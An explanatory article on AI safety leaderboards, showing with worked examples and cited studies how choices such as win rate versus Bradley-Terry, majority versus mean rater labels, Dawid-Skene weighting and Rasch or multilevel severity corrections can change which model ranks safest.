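# How the method of aggregating ratings changes which AI model looks safest

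## What a safety ranking of AI models is made from

A safety ranking lists AI models from safest to least safe, as judged by the people who made the ranking. Most of the models are large language models, which write replies to a user's text. A model that also runs commands and uses other software to carry out a task is an agent. No instrument measures safety directly, so the ranking's makers collect many judgements about what each model did. These come from volunteers who vote for one of two replies, paid annotators who rate replies for harm, or programs that record whether a model complied with a dangerous request. The procedure that turns these judgements into one score or rank per model is the aggregation rule. A different rule can put a different model first even when every judgement stays the same. For example, *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) ran four ranking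 algorithms on the same human votes and got conflicting orders.

### Three kinds of raw data

One kind of judgement is a rating on a scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators scored replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. The first round covered 2,904 replies and produced 47,408 ratings, about 16 per reply. A scale captures degree, so it can distinguish a mildly offensive reply from one that could get someone killed. However, averaging the ratings treats all steps on the scale as equal. A 2 stands for negligible impact, a 4 for long-lasting harm and a 5 for severe and possibly irreversible harm, so the step from 1 to 2 seems smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

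In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better or safer one instead of giving a numerical score. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes how annotators built BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers, by ranking two replies to a prompt by harmfulness and, separately, by helpfulness. Such votes don't measure how safe either reply is on its own, so the preferred reply may still be dangerous and the rejected one may be harmless.

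Pass or fail results show how often a model fails. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores a system by the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's safety standard, across all hazard categories combined. A system with at most 0.1% violations earns the grade "Excellent", while one with at least three times the violation rate of a reference system earns "Poor". Someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, points out that a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals of harmful requests counted, so the firm's index also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

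Researchers can convert one kind of data into another, but they lose information when they do. For example, a cut-off turns a five-point rating into a pass or a fail and discards the difference between a bad reply and a terrible one.

### Items and raters

An item is one thing that a rater judges: a prompt with a model's reply, or one run of an agent. The rater may be a person or another AI model instructed to act as a judge. In the simplest case, every rater judges every item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people judge the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, then removed 19 raters for careless work. The remaining 104 raters each judged every conversation, giving 36,400 verdicts. Collecting this many is expensive, so most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation.

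With so few raters per item, a model's score can depend on how harsh its raters were. Similarly, its record in pairwise votes depends on which models it was compared with.

### One set of votes

Suppose people compare four models, A, B, C and D, by voting on which of two replies is safer. C is new, so few people have judged it.

| Comparison | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model |
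|---|---|---|
| A against D | 180 | 20 |
| B against A | 60 | 40 |
| C against B | 2 | 1 |

The simplest aggregation rule is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, whoever the opponents were.

| Model | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 220 of 300 | 73% |
| C | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| B | 61 of 103 | 59% |
| D | 20 of 200 | 10% |

A looks safest, but 180 of its 220 wins came against D, which has beaten no other model. B won its direct contest with A but was never compared with D, so it had no chance to collect easy wins. C ranks second based on three votes. Two other rules, described below, each produce a different winner from the same 303 votes.

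A comparison graph shows this pattern. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, define it as a network with one node per competitor, in which the weight of each link is the number of comparisons between the two. Here the graph is a chain linking D to A (weight 200), A to B (weight 100) and B to C (weight 3). It is sparse, meaning that many pairs have never been compared (here, three of the six), and uneven, because A took part in 300 comparisons and C in three.

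Sparse data can still support a ranking. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistics of paired comparisons, states that the graph must at least be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. If no chain links two groups of models, the votes cannot determine how to order one group against the other. The example meets this condition, although only three votes connect C to the other models.

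Real votes can be spread just as unevenly across models. Daynauth and colleagues used a dataset from Chatbot Arena, the best-known platform where users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. It held 244,978 comparisons among 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. Their second dataset was nearly even, with 11 models and 501 to 529 comparisons for each. On the even data, all four algorithms ranked the models in almost the same order as the plain win rate, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. On the Chatbot Arena data, the correlations fell to 0.78 to 0.93.

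Part of this has a mathematical explanation. One of the four algorithms fits the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from all comparisons at once. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, includes a proof that Bradley-Terry and the average win rate always produce the same order when all models are compared on the same tasks. A ranker with balanced data can therefore use whichever rule is more convenient, but needs a reason for choosing one with data like the votes on A, B, C and D, where the two orders can differ.

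### Log-odds and confidence intervals

Bradley-Terry strengths come in log-odds. For a chance of winning p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even contest has log-odds of 0. A's record of 180 to 20 against D gives ln(9), or about 2.20, and the same record from D's side gives −2.20. B's 60 to 40 over A gives 0.41.

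Log-odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where percentages bunch together. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while the second adds 2.40 because it cuts losses from 10% to 1%. That kind of reduction is often what matters for safety.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a figure. If the data collection were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of 21% to 94% for C's win rate, so C could be nearly the worst model in the set or nearly unbeatable. A's interval is narrower, at 68% to 78%, but it describes A's chance of winning against the opponents it happened to meet, and two thirds of the time that opponent was D. Another thousand votes from the same mix of opponents would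 narrow the interval further, but A would still have the advantage of facing weak opponents.

When the intervals of two neighbouring models on a list overlap, it is also hard to tell which is better, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes in its account of Chatbot Arena. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) computed intervals for the differences between agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Huang counted an agent as a stable winner if it led by at least two percentage points and the interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, five had a stable winner and 39 were too close or too uncertain to call. The same arithmetic applies to close percentages on safety tests.

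### Why no rule is neutral

More data would narrow C's interval but would not settle which rule to use, because the rules measure different things. A failure rate measures how often a model does something unsafe, a win rate measures how often it does better than its rivals, and a worst-case score measures how bad its weakest area is. In statistics, a score's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate. Huang argues that an order found under one estimand does not justify claiming the same order under another.

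Medical data supply an example. Clinicians on a platform called MOOVE rated replies for harmlessness from −2 to +2 and also voted for the better of two replies. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, set the results side by side, and three models lead on three measures:

| Measure | Leading model | Its result | Its share of failing ratings (−1 or −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmlessness rating | Llama3.3 70B | 1.19 | 6.8% |
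| Fewest failing ratings | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Clinicians' votes | GPT-OSS | 0.82 (Bradley-Terry strength) | 18.0% |

The model that clinicians preferred had the highest share of harmlessness failures of the 12 models listed. The preference and safety results differ partly because the clinicians voted for the better reply, not the safer one. Comparing the mean with the failure count shows the effect of aggregation more clearly, because both use the same ratings. But the means were close, with DeepSeek-Chat's 1.16 well within the margin of error of Llama's 1.19. The models were also not all tested on the same cases, so the table does not show which is safest.

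MLCommons has changed how it combines results across hazard categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presents an earlier benchmark that gave each system its lowest grade from any category, whereas *AILuminate* pools all responses. The two rules can rank the same models differently. Suppose there are seven categories with equal numbers of prompts. One model gives unsafe responses to 1% of prompts in every category, and another to 5% in a single category and none elsewhere. The second model looks safer under pooling, with 0.7% unsafe responses overall against 1%, but the first looks safer under the lowest-grade rule because its worst category has a rate of 1% against 5%. A company could defend using the lowest-grade rule if it fears any serious lapse, or pooling if it wants few lapses overall.

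A model's measured safety also depends on how many times testers try each request. In a test by the company Arena, AI agents complied with a dangerous request in 15% of single runs, but the figure rose to 28.8% when testers tried each request five times, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

Combining the verdicts by majority does not remove the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each measure as a voter and looks for contradictions in HELM MMLU, a set of results on 57 academic subjects. For one subject, formal logic, it compares three models on accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. These majorities form a cycle, so no model ranks first. The paper found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

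Averaging each model's ranks always produces a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. In one history test, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added a weak sixteenth model, after which the two swapped places.

Behind both failures lies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that take several orderings of three or more options, whatever those orderings may be, and return one consistent ordering. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

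- If every measure puts A above B, the combined list does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the measures order those two.
- No single measure always decides the outcome.

The theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible pattern of orderings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works well when the measures share enough structure. One such structure held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. The theorem also does not cover averaging raw scores instead of ranks, but that method requires knowing how much a point on one measure is worth on another.

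The choice of rule often changes little. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, tried four rules for using two AI judges' verdicts on 12 models. On one half of the benchmark, the average rate of successful attacks was 33.1% with one judge alone and 24.0% with the other, yet the same models ranked as most and least vulnerable under all four rules. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested six models with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and found that the safest and least safe models kept their places while those in the middle swapped. Large differences in safety therefore tend to survive a change of method, but models that are close together may change order.

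### Who relies on the order

Close contests matter because people act on these lists. Developers consult safety leaderboards when choosing a model to build on, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety. Artificial Analysis offers its index to help users and decision-makers choose models. Regulators have an interest too. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has proposed safety benchmarks as one of two triggers for identifying systemic risks in general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice for such models relaxes some publication duties for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anyone who builds or checks a ranking has to choose how to combine several raters' verdicts on one reply, and then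 how to average ratings when different people judged different models. Head-to-head votes need a method such as Elo, which updates ratings after each comparison, or the Bradley-Terry model. Further choices are how to score models with little data, how to account for the way the votes came in, and how to merge different harms, tests and repeated runs into one number. The last step is to test whether the model in first place stays there when those choices change.

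## Combining several raters' verdicts on one reply

Raters often disagree about the same reply, so the makers of a ranking have to combine their verdicts into one label or number before comparing models. The simplest method is the majority label, which uses the verdict most raters gave and discards the rest. The mean counts every rater's verdict equally, so a reply that 4 of 10 raters call unsafe counts as 0.4 of an unsafe reply. Some projects replace the panel's verdict with an expert's.

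Under a threshold rule, a reply counts as unsafe if at least a set share of raters call it unsafe. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of that share as a policy decision. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, uses a threshold of 0.5, which is close to taking the majority label. The strictest threshold rule counts a reply as unsafe if even one rater objects.

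### The same verdicts, a different safest model

Suppose models X and Y each write ten replies. For each of X's replies, 40% of raters say it is unsafe. All raters call the same two of Y's replies unsafe, and none call the other eight unsafe.

| Rule | X's unsafe rate | Y's unsafe rate | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0% | 20% | X |
| Mean | 40% | 20% | Y |
| Any rater objects | 100% | 20% | Y |

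Y scores 20% under every rule because its raters never disagree. X's score under a threshold rule drops from 100% to 0% as the threshold passes 40%. Requiring a third of raters to object would therefore put Y first, while requiring half would put X first.

The majority label counts the replies that most people would find unsafe. The mean gives the chance that a randomly chosen person objects to a randomly chosen reply, and the strictest rule counts the replies that anyone objects to. Which matters most depends on why the 40% object. If X's replies insult them, the mean better reflects the harm. If they object only to swearing, which the product doesn't ban, the majority label may be the better guide.

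Panel size also affects the result. The table assumes that exactly 40% of each panel objects to X's replies, but that share varies in panels of the usual three to five raters. If 40% of a large population objects to each of X's replies, a majority will object in 35% of random panels of three and 32% of panels of five. X then looks worse than Y even under the majority label. It takes 17 raters per reply to bring X's expected rate just below Y's 20%. Under the strictest rule, X's expected rate is 78% with three raters and 92% with five. The mean has an expected value of 40% at any panel size, which helps when some models have had more raters per reply than others.

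Decisions based on a single rating per item are unreliable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, they differed from decisions based on the full population of raters for 30% of items.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

All these rules except the expert label give each rater an equal say. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, which estimates how accurate each rater is and weights the verdicts accordingly. Nobody needs to know the correct labels in advance. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the procedure, which for safe and unsafe labels runs as follows:

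1. Give every reply a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct. For each rater, work out how often they flag unsafe replies and how often they flag safe ones. Also work out what share of all replies is unsafe.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each reply is unsafe, given who flagged it and who did not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the figures stop changing.

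Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of replies that are unsafe. For each rater, let u be the chance that they would give the verdict they gave if the reply were unsafe, and s the chance if it were safe. Then

P(unsafe) = p × (product of all u) / [p × (product of all u) + (1 − p) × (product of all s)].

Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe. Anna flags 90% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones, while Ben and Carl each flag 40% of unsafe replies and 20% of safe ones. If Anna flags a reply and the other two pass it, the term for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648, and the term for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256. The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.0648 / 0.0904, or 72%, although two of the three raters called it safe.

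Dawid-Skene improves most on a majority vote when some raters are bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation in which three of twelve raters label each item. When two of the twelve were adversarial, the majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2%. Without adversarial raters, the figures were closer, at 85.4% and 88.7%. The advantage may disappear with larger panels of fairly accurate raters. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a majority vote outperformed Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 such raters, because the more complex method can fit noise.

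Every item in that simulation had a true label. The method assumes that each item has one correct label and that raters choose independently. Both assumptions are doubtful when a group of raters shares a view of what is harmful.

Dawid-Skene can identify careless raters when everyone applies the same standard, but it can't determine whose standard is right. Suppose ten raters judge all 20 replies from X and Y, and the same four object to every one of X's. The opening majority vote labels only Y's two bad replies unsafe. In step 2, the four objectors therefore appear to have raised false alarms on 10 of 18 safe replies, while the other six appear to have made no mistakes. Step 3 changes no labels, and the procedure stops with 0% of X's replies and 20% of Y's labeled unsafe. If the opening labels come from the "any rater objects" rule instead, the four objectors appear to have made no mistakes,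 and the other six appear to have missed 10 of 12 unsafe replies. The procedure then stops with 100% of X's replies labeled unsafe.

### Experts and crowds on the same items

DICES, a dataset by Aroyo and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between an expert and a large crowd. People tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers, and raters judged its last response. One set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by 104 people in the United States. They answered 16 questions on matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. Each verdict therefore already followed the strictest rule, yet only 33% of the verdicts were unsafe. Just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

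A trust and safety expert also gave a verdict on each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts then checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe for 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. Using the expert label instead of the crowd's would therefore raise the chatbot's unsafe rate across the 350 conversations by about 26 percentage points.

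In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found that experts were generally less strict than a diverse pool of raters when judging AI-generated images. They collected ratings of about 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Each image-prompt pair received an average of five ratings from experts trained in safety policy and 32 from a pool of 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. For 25% of the images, most experts said safe while the diverse raters said unsafe. The two groups disagreed most about images showing bias or stereotypes. The diverse raters were often more lenient than the experts about violent images.

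The 25% figure doesn't apply to image generators in general, because the researchers deliberately favoured images on which the experts had split or had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. The two groups also used different scales. The experts chose between safe, unsafe and unsure, while the other raters scored harm from 0 to 4, once for themselves and once for other people. The researchers took the higher of each rater's two scores and then the most common result for each image, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on which score counts as unsafe.

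Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to mental health prompts. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The measure is near 1 when raters give the same reply similar scores and near 0 when the scores depend mostly on who is rating. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most harm.

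More training might not make the psychiatrists agree. In interviews, they gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A single expert's label may therefore reflect which expert the ranker hired, while averaging all three ratings can produce a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would defend.

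### Noise or a minority view

Supporters of the majority label argue that it reduces the effect of individual raters' mistakes. Suppose a reply has a correct label and each rater independently finds it 80% of the time. A single rater is then wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three 10%, a majority of five 6% and a majority of eleven about 1%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful election-related posts, cites this fall in error to justify using the majority label from three human annotators.

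Careless raters are also a problem. Some of the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed from their smaller set had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Rules that act on a single objection are especially vulnerable to such raters. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless replies by mistake, a panel of three will flag 14% of them under the strictest rule, and a panel of 100 more than 99%.

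These arguments are stronger against acting on one objection than for using the majority label. The mean can also handle random mistakes, which narrow the gaps between models but don't reverse their expected order if they are equally common for every model. Quality checks can remove careless raters without discarding everyone who disagrees. Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate only if most people judge the reply correctly. If X's replies are harmful and only 40% of people recognise the harm, a larger panel makes the majority label wrong more often.

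That last possibility is the main argument against majority labels, because the people a reply harms may be a minority of the raters. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?*, using a later version of the image data. They repeatedly drew a panel of five ratings from one demographic group and another five from everyone else, then averaged each panel's ratings to decide whether the image was unsafe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other panels usually passed. Each of these groups therefore changed the outcome for about 5% or 6% of the 450 bias images in the set. That share is small, but it could decide a close comparison between two models.

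There is also evidence that many dissenting raters understood the item. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators label each post and highlight the words behind their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. A majority vote can't correct that kind of disagreement, because neither side has made a mistake.

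A defender of the majority label can answer that not every objection comes from someone at risk of harm, and that a rule that defers to every small group would fail almost any reply. Sincere dissent is also hard to separate from noise, as Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. One possible test is whether a rater's verdicts follow a consistent rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a simple model that predicts each annotator's verdicts from the concepts in the text. In a controlled test, the researchers instructed one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. The researchers then applied the method to the DICES raters to identify perspectives that a majority vote would suppress.

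A threshold between a single objection and a majority, such as 20% or 30% of raters, would let a sizeable minority count while ignoring most isolated errors, provided that each reply has enough raters. With three raters, one objection is 33%, so such a threshold is the same as the strictest rule, under which one objection is enough. Rankers could also publish separate scores for each group of raters, but this requires enough people from each group.

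### When the choice of label changes the ranking

Disagreement over labels changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. If switching from the crowd's label to the expert's added 26 points to every model's unsafe rate, every model would look less safe, but the order would stay the same. Two models swap places only when a new rule shifts one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. Switching from the mean to the majority label lowers X's rate by 40 points and leaves Y's unchanged, so X goes from 20 points above Y to 20 points below.

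DICES can't show how often this happens in practice, because it contains only one chatbot's conversations. In the image study, experts and diverse raters disagreed more about bias than about violent or sexual content. This suggests that a model that mostly fails by producing stereotypes would gain more from expert labels than one that mostly fails by producing gore.

A few recent studies have rescored the same models under different labels. One of them, *DelegationBench* (2026), tests whether AI agents know when to ask a person before acting. Three annotators labelled its 156 scenarios. They agreed unanimously on 79, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on the other seven. *DelegationBench* then scored ten models against each annotator separately. The scores varied widely between annotators, but the same three models formed the top group every time.

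In the Korean benchmark *KSAFE-MM*, the safest and least safe models kept their places under every rule, but the order of the models in between was less stable. Two AI judges rated the responses, and a response could be counted as unsafe if either judge objected or only if both did. On the half of the benchmark that covers general risks, the average unsafe rate was 37.9% under the first rule and 19.2% under the second. The rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was only 0.52, which means that about 16 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models changed order, although the paper describes the ranking as highly stable. On the half about Korean culture, the correlation was 0.85, which means that about five pairs changed order.

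The two judges' reasons suggest how such reversals could arise. In one published example, the first judge passed a sarcastic comment about protesting delivery workers because it contained no usable instructions, while the second flagged it as condescending. In another, the first judge flagged a list of manipulation techniques that the second considered educational. A model that tends to produce one of these kinds of reply would rank lower under the judge that flags it than under the other.

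Guerdan and colleagues studied a related problem, ranking AI judges by their agreement with human raters. They proved that two ways of scoring can rank the judges in opposite orders for some sets of ratings unless one score always rises when the other does. They also found that random human errors had a limited effect on the ranking when they affected only the human labels, since every judge is then scored against the same flawed labels.

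When every rater judges every model and the verdicts are averaged, a harsh rater lowers all the models' scores alike, so the ranking doesn't change. If different people judge different models, one model may have had harsher raters, and no rule for combining the verdicts on a single reply can correct for that.

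## Averaging ratings when models were judged by different people

The mean-of-raters score is the average of the ratings a model's replies received. It ranks models fairly when every rater judges every model on the same prompts. It also works when raters are assigned to models at random and each model has enough raters for harsh and lenient ones to balance out. Otherwise, it can rank two models in the wrong order.

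Suppose model P deserves 3.5 on a five-point safety scale and model Q deserves 3.8. Lenient raters give half a point more than a model deserves, and harsh raters half a point less. P gets eight lenient ratings and two harsh ones, and Q gets the reverse.

| Model | Lenient ratings | Harsh ratings | Raw mean | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 at 4.0 | 2 at 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Q | 2 at 4.3 | 8 at 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

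The raw means put P first. More ratings in the same proportions would only make this mistake look more certain.

Random assignment usually prevents this. Suppose half of all raters are lenient and each of the 20 ratings comes from a different, randomly chosen person. Ignoring other sources of error, the raw means are in the wrong order about 6% of the time and tied another 7%. With 100 raters per model, a reversal almost never happens. This depends on the number of raters, not the number of ratings. If one person rates all of P's replies and another rates all of Q's, rating a thousand more replies will not cancel the difference between the two people.

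### Separating the model from the rater

An additive model treats each rating as a sum:

score = model + rater + item + random error.

Suppose one lenient person and one harsh person gave all 20 ratings in the table. The lenient person gave P 4.0 and Q 4.3, and the harsh person gave them 3.0 and 3.3, so both put Q ahead by 0.3. Each model scored a full point higher with the lenient person. If the two rater terms must average zero, they are +0.5 and −0.5, which leaves 3.5 for P and 3.8 for Q. Real ratings are noisier, so software computes the values that best fit all the scores. The item term adjusts for differences between prompts in the same way. Without it, a rater who happened to judge the most dangerous prompts would look harsh.

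The method needs overlap between raters. Someone must have judged both P and Q, or a chain of raters must link them. For example, one rater might have judged P and a third model, and another rater that third model and Q. A comparison graph must meet the same condition. If the lenient person had judged only P and the harsh person only Q, the means would be 4.0 and 3.3, and no calculation could show whether the difference came from the models or the raters. A ranker can guarantee overlap by giving every rater a small shared set of replies from all the models.

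Uneven overlap makes the corrected scores less precise. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of one point, the corrected gap between P and Q has a standard error of 0.56, compared with 0.45 for the gap between the raw means. Twenty ratings are therefore too few to establish a lead of 0.3, which would take about 270 ratings split between the raters in the same proportions.

### Centring each rater

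A simpler remedy is to subtract each rater's own average from their scores before averaging by model. In the example, the lenient person's average is 4.06 and the harsh person's is 3.24. After centring, P averages −0.10 and Q +0.10. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.19. The harsh person judged mostly the better model, which raised their average, so subtracting that average removes part of the model's advantage.

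With more models, centring can create an error even when raters are equally severe. Suppose one rater gives P 3.5 and a weak model 2.5, so P is 0.5 above that rater's average. A second gives Q 3.8 and a strong model 4.6, so Q is 0.4 below that rater's average. After centring, P looks better than Q. A third rater judges the weak and strong models and finds them 2.1 points apart. An additive model can use that gap to compare P and Q. P is 1.0 above the weak model and Q is 1.3 above it, so Q leads by 0.3.

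Centring each person's ratings changes little when models are assigned to people at random. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. People used the slider very differently. Eight participants received the same greeting, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and gave it scores from 21 to 100. Yet the models ranked in practically the same order whether the researchers averaged raw scores or first adjusted for each participant's average and spread. Four randomly chosen models had answered each opening prompt, so no model faced an unusually harsh group.

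Kirk and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about such adjustments. A participant may give low scores throughout because they use the scale harshly, or because the models serve their community badly. Centring removes the difference in both cases. The two explanations can't be separated in the PRISM data, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rated different replies. Having everyone rate the same replies would help, since a rater who scores them lower than everyone else is applying a stricter standard, though that standard may still reflect a harm that other raters miss.

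### Many-facet Rasch models

The additive model assumes that a lenient rater adds the same amount everywhere on the scale. That can't hold near the top. A reply that deserves 4.8 cannot receive 5.3, so lenient raters bunch the best models together. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, applies the correction to log-odds instead. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it sets

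ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = model − item − rater − step k.

In a safety ranking, the model term is the AI model's safety, the item term is how hard the prompt is to handle safely, and the rater term is the rater's severity. The step term is the difficulty of moving from a rating of k − 1 to k, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal. On a pass or fail test, a rater who is harsher by one unit of log-odds lowers a 50% pass rate to 27%, but a 95% pass rate only to about 87%.

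*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this model for scoring AI systems, so that a system does not outrank another just because its judge was more lenient. It also warns that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data cannot fix this error.

In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch model to place nine AI raters on the same severity scale as human annotators. The human ratings came from a dataset in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments for hate speech. All nine AI raters flagged content more readily than the median human. If a ranking combined human and AI ratings without correcting for this difference, a model judged mostly by AI raters would tend to look less safe.

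The study also shows why one severity figure per rater may not be enough. Sachdeva and Boudol let each AI rater's severity vary with the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine raters were quicker to flag comments about Muslims than their general severity would predict, while most were slower to flag comments about gay people. If one AI model's failures mostly target Muslims and another's mostly target gay people, a constant correction for each rater would leave part of the bias in place. Reversing the order of the questions also nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a more hateful category over the one below it.

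The basic model also assumes that raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that let consistency differ between raters, but notes that these usually still assume a rater is equally severe toward all subjects and over time. A rater who grows tired or hardened after reading hundreds of disturbing replies would violate that assumption.

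Large differences in severity do not always change a ranking much. In a preregistered analysis, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ranked AI judges of student essays by their agreement with human graders, before and after correcting for severity. Several neighbouring judges swapped places after the correction, but randomly shuffled corrections produced larger swaps. The test ranked judges of essays, so it is only indirect evidence about how models rank on safety.

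### Multilevel models and rater groups

When each person gives only a few ratings, it is hard to estimate how severe each rater is. A multilevel model estimates effects for groups of raters as well as for individuals, and pulls the estimates for people with little data towards the average (a form of shrinkage). In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to the DICES safety ratings, combining both sets of conversations for a total of 101,286 ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations. The models predicted each rating (safe, unsure or unsafe) from the rater's race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, with a separate term for each rater and each conversation.

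Groups of raters can judge the same conversation very differently. In one example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters who judged the conversation, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

Across all conversations, however, race or ethnicity had no clear effect on its own once the statistical model held the other characteristics constant. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were roughly half those of White men. Younger raters called conversations unsafe more often than older raters did.

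Groups also differed in how strongly they reacted to more harmful content. Among women of average age and education, the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would judge a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts had labelled benign to 53% for those labelled extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The study had just ten Indigenous raters, so the size of this difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, adding a constant to one group's scores would not make them equivalent to another's.

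Individual raters also differed a great deal. By the study's estimates, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by about 2.2, after allowing for demographics. A conversation one standard deviation worse than average multiplied them by 2.4, so the verdict depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. Without demographics in the model, the figure for raters was 2.3, so a ranking that corrected only for group membership would leave most of the differences between individuals in place.

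Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined what a higher score means when different groups give it, using the 0-to-4 harm scores that Rastogi and colleagues had collected for AI-generated images. For each group, they measured whether items with higher scores were more likely to be real violations and how well the scores separated violations from other items.

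Judged against trained experts' verdicts, the Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure. Among East Asian raters, an expert-confirmed violation did not consistently become more likely as scores rose from 1 to 3. Both groups still distinguished violations from acceptable images about as well as the others did. Subtracting a constant from their scores would not fix the problem, because the steps between scores differed in meaning.

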